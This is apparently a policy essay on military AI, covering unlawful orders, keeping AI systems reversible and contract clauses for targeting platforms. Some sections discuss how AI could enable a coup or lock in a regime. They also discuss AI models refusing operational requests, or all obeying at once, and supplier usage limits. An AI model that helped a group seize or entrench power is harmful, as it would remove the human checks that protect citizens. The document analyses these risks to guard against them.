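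A 2025 poll of 818 active-duty members of the US military found that 80% understood they had a duty to uphold the Constitution, human rights and humanitarian law even if ordered to violate them (UMass Amherst, 2025). Whether they would actually disobey is a "murkier question", according to Charli Carpenter, who directs the lab that ran the poll (UMass Amherst, *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*). The poll is evidence that American troops know about this check on their commanders, but it can't show how many would risk their careers to use it.

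The risk is real because military law presumes that orders are lawful, and a soldier who wrongly refuses one can face a court-martial. Maurer (2026) argues in *Congress Must Define ‘Unlawful Order’ Under Military Law* that without clear definitions, commanders may issue unlawful orders and troops may obey them. The question became political in November 2025, when six members of Congress posted a video urging the military and intelligence services to disobey illegal orders. President Trump called the video seditious, and the Pentagon opened an investigation into one of the six, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain.

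AI could make it harder to recognize an unlawful order. A soldier ordered to fire on a peaceful crowd can see the crowd, but an officer using Maven sees a box around a vehicle and a list of aircraft that could strike it. If the vehicle is an ambulance the software has mislabeled, the officer may have no reason to object. The problem would be worse for staff who rarely question the software's recommendations.

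Civilians who build military technology can also refuse to take part, as Google employees did over Project Maven. Their protest failed to stop the project, just as General Xu's refusal failed to stop the operation, because somebody else was willing to do the job.

### AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines what could happen if a small group tried to take power. Davidson discusses the paper in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), which introduces him as a senior research fellow at the Forethought Institute who studies how quickly AI might advance.

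Davidson and colleagues start from the fact that nobody can seize a country alone. A political leader or general who tries needs many people to cooperate, and any of them might refuse or expose the plan. If AI could do these people's work, the leader would need fewer of them. The head of an AI company could pose a similar danger. Davidson and colleagues are concerned with someone who deliberately seeks power, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of control that could happen without anyone intending it.

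The danger would depend on whom the AI systems obey, whether outsiders can detect a hidden loyalty, and whether one group alone has the most capable systems. Davidson and colleagues recommend designing AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, letting outsiders inspect them, and giving several institutions access to advanced AI. Under these proposals, rules built into the software would replace some of the check that people provide.

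That would be hard to reconcile with what the Pentagon wants from its suppliers. Under Secretary Emil Michael worried that a model might refuse a request during an operation, and Judge Katsas shared that concern. An "any lawful use" clause doesn't require a supplier to permit an illegal seizure of power. But somebody has to decide what is lawful, often quickly and with incomplete information. Maurer's complaint about unclear definitions would apply even more to engineers trying to write the rule in advance.

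If 1,000 soldiers receive an unlawful order, each can judge it separately, and a few may refuse even if most obey, but 1,000 copies of one AI model would probably respond in much the same way. A good rule about when to refuse could stop all of them from helping, but if the rule had a gap, they might all obey. A mistaken rule could also block a legitimate operation everywhere at once. Whoever writes these rules would hold a great deal of power, which is a reason not to leave them to one company or one official.

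A leader who replaced people with AI would still depend on the engineers and cloud companies that keep it running. The AI might also fail to obey, and a leader who had dismissed most human staff would have few people to turn to. These risks should make a cautious leader hesitate, but one close to losing power might accept them.

The paper warns that people could lose the ability to stop a coup by refusing to take part. It supports this with reasoning but has no evidence of how likely such a coup is, because no country has experienced one. Its main premise is persuasive because plotters have needed other people's cooperation throughout history. It is much harder to say how soon AI could replace that cooperation.

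### Could other institutions make up for the loss?

Democracies rely on civilian institutions as well as soldiers to restrain a leader. The United States has two chambers of Congress, independent courts, 50 state governments and a press that the president doesn't control. Someone who controlled the Pentagon's software would still not control all of these institutions. This is a strong reason to doubt that results from China apply directly to the United States.

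But these institutions partly depend on people's willingness to refuse orders. In South Korea, lawmakers could vote because some soldiers held back, and those soldiers had good reason to, since they could expect parliament and the courts to judge them later. A prosecutor can charge a commander who obeys an unlawful order, but the threat of prison does not deter software. It would still matter to the person who instructed the software, if investigators could prove who that was.

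AI could also strengthen the institutions that oversee the government. In Pflugerville, Texas, outside agencies searched the city's license plate data 1.6 million times. Reading a log of that many searches, at ten seconds each, would take a reporter more than two years of full-time work. A language model could sort the stated reasons for the searches much faster and pick out the ones worth investigating. The Government Accountability Office and congressional committees could use similar help with contracts and test reports.

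The main obstacle for overseers is access. No public records law like the one used in Pflugerville would force the Pentagon to release a classified list of Maven's targets. To analyze such records with AI, a committee would need the records, an approved model on a classified network and staff who could check the model's answers. The executive branch controls much of that access and can spend far more on AI than Congress does. So AI is likely to help overseers most in city governments and other places where records are already open.

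### Could a regime stay in power indefinitely?

*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the most detailed case for this possibility. The paper uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can do essentially all the mental work that people can. It uses "lock-in" to mean that an institution's goals stay fixed and the institution keeps the power to pursue them, which is a broader sense than the cost of leaving a system.

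Finnveden and colleagues begin with why institutions have failed to last. Leaders die, and their successors want different things. Officials lose faith in the original goals or rebel, and foreign powers invade. An institution run by AGI might avoid these problems, because its staff would not age and it could keep exact copies of its goals and of the systems that apply them.

Copying errors need not build up over time either. Suppose an institution keeps three copies of a record, compares them every year and corrects any copy that differs from the other two. If each copy independently has a one in a million chance of an error in a given year, the chance that two or more have errors in the same year is about three in a trillion. More copies would reduce the risk further.

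Preserving a text doesn't guarantee that people will keep interpreting it the same way. The words of the US Constitution have changed much less since 1791 than judges' interpretations of them. Finnveden and colleagues answer that an institution could preserve both its written goals and the AI systems that interpret them, and consult those systems about new situations. This is reasonable if the systems behave consistently in untested circumstances, which is a large assumption.

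They conclude that such an institution could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and let it defend itself. They claim only that this would be technically possible and do not say that governments are likely to do it. One country's control over its own army and police would fall far short of the power they describe.

The forecast could easily be wrong because it covers such a long time. A regime with a 1% chance of ending each year has even odds of lasting 69 years, about as long as the Soviet Union existed. For even odds of lasting a million years, its yearly chance of ending would have to be below one in 1.4 million. No one has enough experience to support such a precise estimate, and one overlooked danger could make it wrong by a factor of thousands.

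Holden Karnofsky had used the idea of lock-in to argue that this may be the most important century in history, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he called the main discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* later made a much fuller argument but could not give a historical example. The Chinese data don't provide one either, because a drop in unrest over a few years is almost no evidence of whether a regime will survive for centuries.

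A government that used AI to ignore its legislature and courts for even 20 years could defeat a rollback, because by then most of the officers who knew how to work without the software would have retired.

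## What would keep these systems reversible, and what would that cost?

A government that wants to be able to leave an AI system has to start paying for that option while it is still happy with the system. Several measures can help, but each reduces only some of the obstacles to leaving. For example, making a supplier easy to replace may not help a legislature that wants the government to stop doing the task altogether.

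### Owning the data layer

Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its ability to develop, maintain and oversee key parts of its AI infrastructure, above all the data systems that models learn from and process. During World War II, they write, government planners set the terms on which companies made weapons. From the late 1970s, the government increasingly left this work to industry, expecting competition to bring faster and cheaper innovation. After the Cold War, the industry merged into a few dominant firms, and costs did not fall. Toh and Mullins would still have the government buy commercial technology where it saves money.

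An army that owns its data layer can replace a supplier at lower cost. For example, a radar track, a satellite image and an intercepted signal may all come from the same ship. If the army, rather than the old supplier, holds the file that links them, a new supplier can load it and no one has to work out the links again for every ship.

Engineers call such a set of categories and links an ontology. Ryan McLean, who used to lead the Maven Smart System program, writes in Modern War Institute's *Shattering the Software Stovepipes* that the company Technergetics has built government-owned ontology software that already runs on military networks. The Pentagon's Open DAGIR project is also meant to bring other companies' tools into a government-owned data environment. It is unclear how many of Maven's definitions the government could move from there to another platform.

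McLean also describes a problem that would cost less to fix. The standards that military software needs to exchange data are scattered across separate websites and closed networks, and the Pentagon has published many of them only as PDFs, which software can't use directly. He wants a single registry that any approved developer can search. The military already runs a smaller one for the Tactical Assault Kit, a widely used software suite.

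### Thirty years of modular open systems

A modular open system has parts that connect through widely supported or government-owned interfaces, so the buyer can replace one part without redesigning the rest. The Pentagon has encouraged this approach for 30 years, and Congress now requires it in major weapons programs wherever practicable. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2025) found that 14 of the 20 recent programs it examined reported using the approach at least to some extent. None of the 20 had formally compared the approach's lifetime costs and benefits, and only four had listed the minimum set of major components when they asked companies for proposals.

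Most programs that rejected the modular approach did so because of immediate costs or delays. The Air Force dropped plans for a modular radar on its B-52 bombers because the design would have added $40 million to $60 million to the cost and officials feared it would take too long. Even without the modular design, the radar fell ten months behind schedule, partly because of test failures.

Whether a missile gets a modular design depends heavily on senior officials, as two missiles based on the same older design show. The Navy decided it could not afford a modular version and did not obtain the data rights it would have needed. The Air Force program first proposed repackaging the Navy's missile, but its leaders refused and paid for a modular design. They expect development to take longer and cost more, but later upgrades to be much cheaper and faster.

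Open designs have had some successes. Pentagon cost officials told GAO that they had saved money and made upgrades more flexible for the P-8A patrol aircraft and submarine combat systems. In February 2026 the Air Force announced that autonomy software from two companies was running on drones through an interface standard the government owns. RTX Collins's software flew on a General Atomics aircraft and Shield AI's on an Anduril aircraft, according to Defense One's *Flight tests validate mix-and-match approach to robot-wingman autonomy* (2026).

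These drones are new, so their makers could design for the standard from early on. Changing an existing product, such as Maven, costs more. None of the successes shows that openness makes it easier to give up a function, because in each case the military was improving something it meant to keep.

Modularity can also reduce performance. In *Compiling Advantage*, Lord and Patt trace the F-35 fighter's slow software updates to an early decision to integrate its systems tightly for better performance. The aircraft gained impressive capabilities, but new blocks of software can take years.

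In the January AI strategy memo (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth told program managers to make AI suppliers document their interfaces well enough for other companies to connect without the main contractor's help. That is a good standard, because rivals can do little with an interface that only the original supplier can explain. But the memo also created a board that can waive any requirement not set by law, presumably including this one.

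### Rights to inspect

Toh and Ayoub recommend that the Pentagon negotiate enough data rights to audit the commercial systems it uses. They cite the F-35 program, where an early decision to leave maintenance to the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, has made it hard for the Pentagon to oversee repairs and control costs.

A September 2025 Army memo reported "critical deficiencies" in a battlefield communications system from Palantir, Anduril, Microsoft and other contractors. According to the memo, the Army could not control what users saw or did because of the system's "black box" design. The Army says it dealt with the problems immediately.

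Inspection rights mainly help a government restrict how officials use a system. For example, a ban on searching for certain people is hard to enforce if nobody can read the search log.

### A second supplier in live use

Emil Michael told Vincent and other reporters that the Pentagon no longer wants to rely on a single AI model. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies for its classified networks and promised an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock", according to the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*.

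The Defense Department's agreements with eight companies may give it fewer than eight working alternatives. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) found it unclear whether all eight had approval to operate on classified networks. Several, such as Nvidia and Oracle, mainly sell chips or cloud computing. A second supplier gives real protection only if some staff already use its product for daily work, so that the security approval, connections and trained users are in place before anyone needs them. This requires the government to pay for duplicate licenses and training.

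### The decision-sovereignty framework

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, propose a design in which any model is replaceable. They say a state has "decision sovereignty" if it controls six things:

- which AI outputs may inform which military actions
- which model handles each task
- which version of a model runs, and when it changes
- when the system refuses a request or passes it to a more senior person
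- the records needed for a later review
- the final approval of any action

They also list five ways a supplier can gain influence without giving any orders. It can write usage rules into the model, change the model in an update, threaten to withdraw it, or keep its workings secret. Staff may also come to expect only what the product offers.

In Wei and Shu's design, commercial models do the analysis and state-owned software controls how officers use that analysis. Suppose a model identifies a truck as a missile launcher. The state's software puts the answer into a standard format, checks it against the rules for that kind of target and passes it to an officer, who decides. If the supplier withdraws the model, the software sends the next image to another one. If no model is available, staff continue in a slower mode planned in advance. Wei and Shu suggest that buyers check whether the mission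 can go on if one supplier changes its policy, withdraws its service or fails certification.

The test is useful, but the design is unproven. Wei and Shu report no experiment and withhold the details of the proprietary method behind it. Someone also has to build the controlling software. Maven probably already performs much of that function for the Pentagon, and Palantir owns Maven, so the Pentagon could pass the test for every language model but fail it for Maven itself.

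### Rehearsing an exit and working without AI

A timed rehearsal can reveal undocumented dependencies. Suppose an exit plan allows 30 days to move one headquarters to another platform, but the first attempt takes 75 because the ammunition map relies on a program everyone had forgotten. Engineers document the program, and the next attempt takes 40 days. Legislators then have a measured switching time instead of an estimate from the supplier or the ministry. No defense ministry seems to have published such a rehearsal for a command platform.

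Exercises without AI preserve the skills needed to withdraw an AI function, and the staff time would be cheap compared with the price of Maven. But Hegseth's January memo discourages such exercises by ordering a funding review of those that "do not meaningfully incorporate AI". A commander who plans a week of manual targeting may therefore put the exercise's budget at risk, but could avoid this by switching the AI off for one day of a longer exercise.

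Such a day would also show how much the AI helps. Toh and Ayoub cite a 2024 Bloomberg report that Maven's image software correctly identified tanks about 60% of the time in near-perfect conditions and 30% in snow, while soldiers managed 84%. The software has probably improved since then, so a legislature deciding whether to keep a function needs a current comparison.

### Expiry dates that delete the data

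Legislatures often renew surveillance powers when they expire, so an expiry date does little by itself. It has more effect if the agency must also delete its data unless the legislature votes to keep it. If the legislature doesn't act, the agency then loses the archive as well as the legal power, and it can't keep its files while it waits for a friendlier majority.

Deletion suits a police database better than a targeting system, whose records may be the only evidence of why a strike killed civilians. A ministry could use a deletion rule to destroy that evidence, so the law would have to require the ministry to send strike records to an archive outside its control before deleting the rest.

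### In-house technical staff

All of these measures require people inside the government who can read the software and challenge a supplier's claims about it. Toh and Ayoub report that the Pentagon has relied on Scale AI, one of its language model vendors, even to develop a framework for testing such models.

In June 2026 the Pentagon began recruiting young technical staff for a two-year "War Force" (Tucker 2026, *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation*). This may help it adopt AI, but many recruits will leave at about the time they come to understand the systems well. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Pentagon Needs AI Talent* describes how bureaucratic hiring can drive away qualified candidates. Funding is another obstacle. Officials at the Air Force command that buys and maintains equipment told GAO that the defense secretary's office had turned down their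 request for funds to hire experts in modular design.

### An invented contract for a targeting platform

An army buying a targeting platform could ask for the following clauses before it signs the contract, while it can still choose between two bidders.

| Clause | What it provides | Rollback it makes easier |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Every quarter, the supplier hands over all categories, thresholds and links in a format other software can read | Replacing the supplier |
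| Interfaces | Any approved company can connect a model or data feed without the supplier's help | Replacing the supplier of one part |
| Inspection | Army engineers can test the software, and its logs stay on army servers | Restricting uses |
| Permitted uses | The army may use the platform only against military targets abroad | Restricting uses |
| Second supplier | The army can give a tenth of its headquarters to a rival without penalty | Replacing the supplier |
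| Exit rehearsal | Once a year the supplier helps move one headquarters to the rival within 30 days, or loses 5% of its fee | Replacing the supplier |
| Off switch | The army can turn off target ranking while maps and messages keep working, and does so for one week a quarter | Withdrawing a function |
| Expiry | After three years the contract ends and both sides delete the data, except strike records, unless parliament votes to continue | Dismantling the system |

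Half of the clauses mainly help the army change suppliers. Only the off switch prepares the army to work without one of the platform's functions, and only if staff use the week to rank targets themselves.

Parliament doesn't sign the contract, so the army and the supplier could agree to change any clause. The supplier has little reason to object if the army wants to use the platform more widely or for longer. Parliament would therefore have to put the permitted uses and the expiry date into law as well.

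The cost depends on how much bargaining power the clauses give the army. In the earlier invented example, an army paid $100 million a year for its platform although a rival charged $60 million, because switching would have cost $200 million, or $40 million a year over a five-year renewal. If the clauses halved that to $20 million a year, the supplier could charge no more than $80 million a year before switching became cheaper for the army.

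Suppose the second platform costs an extra $14 million a year, 40 engineers cost $10 million, and the rehearsals and manual weeks cost $6 million. The army would spend $30 million and save $20 million, so it would pay a net $10 million a year for the ability to leave. It would pay more if suppliers charged extra for handing over their definitions.

### Easier to replace a supplier, harder for a supplier to refuse

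Pentagon officials want several suppliers partly so that no single company's restrictions can bind them, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Pentagon Broadens AI Partnerships* (2026). The Defense Department said the companies in the May agreements had accepted "any lawful use", the Miami Herald reported. A supplier can enforce limits only while the customer would struggle to replace it. Measures that make suppliers easier to replace therefore also weaken limits like those Anthropic tried to keep.

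OpenAI seems to have seen this problem. When it defended its Pentagon deal, it asked the department to offer the same terms to all AI companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*. OpenAI also said its models would run only on cloud networks, not on "edge" servers, which are closer to the equipment that uses them. If a rival offers the Pentagon a model for those servers, OpenAI's condition will limit only OpenAI. Identical terms would close that gap, but a few companies would then be setting military policy together.

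Wei and Shu count a supplier's usage rules among the threats to a state, but they treat the state as a single owner. A defense ministry could control all six elements on their list and still ignore its parliament.

Being able to switch suppliers does not make an institution able to stop using AI. Staff may even get less practice working without it, because a backup model takes over whenever the first one fails.

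### Security, speed and the risk in war

Acquisition officials told GAO that publicly available interfaces could help an adversary find weaknesses. A second platform also adds connections to secure. If 20 data feeds connect directly to each platform, the army has 20 connections to protect with one platform and 40 with two. A shared government data layer would cut the 40 to 22, one for each feed and platform, but an attacker who broke into the layer could corrupt both platforms at once.

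Hegseth's main objection would probably be delay. The January memo describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and requires officials to make new models available within 30 days of their public release. Testing each model on two platforms would make that deadline harder to meet. If a rival's army gets a much better model several weeks earlier, soldiers could die as a result.

But skipping these measures can slow a military down later. The Navy left modularity out of its hypersonic missile program because it needed the weapon urgently, and GAO warned that adding it afterward might require costly redesign. The F-35 has had a similar problem, with a long wait for new software. A military that can connect a new model without its main contractor's help should be able to adopt better models sooner.

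During a war, practising a switch to another supplier and spending weeks working without the system would take trained people away from operations, so a commander could reasonably postpone both. Copying the platform's definitions and logs to government servers would take almost no time from the officers choosing targets, and it would let another company start work if the supplier failed.
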